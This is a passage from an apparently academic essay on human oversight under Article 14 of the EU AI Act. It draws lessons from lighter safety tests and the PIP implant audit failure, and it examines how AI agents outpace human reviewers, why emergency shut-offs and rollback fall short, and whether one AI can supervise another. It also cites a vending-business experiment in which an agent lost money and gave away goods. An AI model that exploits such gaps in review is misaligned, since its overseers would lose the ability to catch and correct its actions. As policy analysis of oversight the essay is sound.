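Young children used to start many fires by playing with lighters. Since 1994, the United States has required most lighters to pass a test in which children aged 42 to 51 months try to operate a lighter that produces a sound or signal instead of a flame. The design passes only if at least 85% of them fail. In a 2002 study in the journal *Injury Prevention*, Smith, Greene and Singh compared lighter fires before and after the rule. The share started by children under five fell from 71% to 48%, and they estimated that the rule had reduced such fires by 58%. The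 European standard EN 13869 uses a similar test, and the EU has required child resistance for most lighters since 2007.

The lighter standard worked because it measured what people did with the product. A rule requiring a warning label and a design file would have been easier to meet but would probably have prevented fewer fires. The standard also shows that a safety rule can set a pass mark for human behaviour even though people vary. The comparison with human oversight is imperfect because a lighter is equally hard to operate in every home, while an overseer's attention varies with the workload.

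Outside assessment can fail, as it did with the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It did not examine the business records or order implant tests. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

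In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though they had to act if there were signs of a problem. EU lawmakers then made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. PIP's case is extreme because it deceived its assessors, but a bank could look better than it is during an announced visit without committing fraud, by giving its reviewers a lighter workload that day. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars also criticise the use of private assessors because they have contracts with the providers they assess.

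Both product-safety cases suggest that the content of the test matters more than who carries it out. They are a better guide to what providers will do, since providers sell a product that can be tested, than to what deployers will do, since deployers' staffing changes from week to week. In that respect, a deployer's oversight is more like the daily handling of personal data than the manufacture of a lighter.

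### The case for and against a repeat

Those who expect Article 14 to produce mostly paperwork can draw on Edelman's and Waldman's theory, and on Laux and Ruschemeier's expectation that providers will treat the automation-bias duty as a duty to display a notice. Gauci adds that "the obligations that bite hardest are those you can audit". Their combined argument is that deployers save money when review is quick, inspectors can most easily check files and buttons, and outsiders cannot see the rest. Outsiders can see less under the AI Act than they could under the GDPR, when campaigners could at least see the cookie banners.

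The opposing case starts from Bamberger and Mulligan's finding that an open-ended duty can strengthen a company's in-house experts when regulators are active. The Dutch data protection authority and the EDPS add that organisations can test their reviewers. Authorities also have far fewer organisations to watch than there are websites with banners, and they can inspect without notice. McClune believes that real oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after", which is plausible for errors that cost the deployer money.

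The sceptics have the better argument about the daily work of overseers, because the optimists' case there depends almost entirely on authorities that many countries had not yet appointed in June. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in November 2026. The optimists are more convincing about what providers build, since a buyer, an assessor or an inspector can test a control before anyone relies on it.

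### When the system acts faster than people can review

AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, weaken both arguments. Both depend on an overseer being able to do the job properly if the deployer allows enough time. Suppose a recruitment agent takes 600 actions an hour, such as reading applications, contacting referees and sending rejections. A person who needs one minute to review each action can check 60 an hour, so the company would need ten reviewers to check everything, which would remove most of the reason for using the agent.

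Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual emergency controls solve this. An automatic shut-off works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and an agent's work can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. A company can cancel an interview, but it can't take back a message that a referee has already read. They conclude that Article 14 assumes a degree of control that is hard to achieve with agents.

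That conclusion applies most strongly to a person who tries to follow every step. A provider could instead let the agent read and sort applications freely but hold back every rejection until a recruiter has considered it. This would also help the company comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. If 5% of the 600 actions were rejections, the recruiter would have 30 to review each hour, or two minutes for each, which may still be too short for a fair review. The recruiter would also miss a good candidate whom the agent had ranked so low that nobody ever made a decision.

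AI agents also make the GDPR's consent rules harder to apply. An agent booking a trip may click through a dozen cookie banners that its user never sees, and it is doubtful that those clicks express anyone's informed choice.

Another possible remedy is to have one AI system supervise another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. A later version, with better models and tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Article 14 requires oversight by people, so a supervising agent could alert the human overseer to problems but not replace them.
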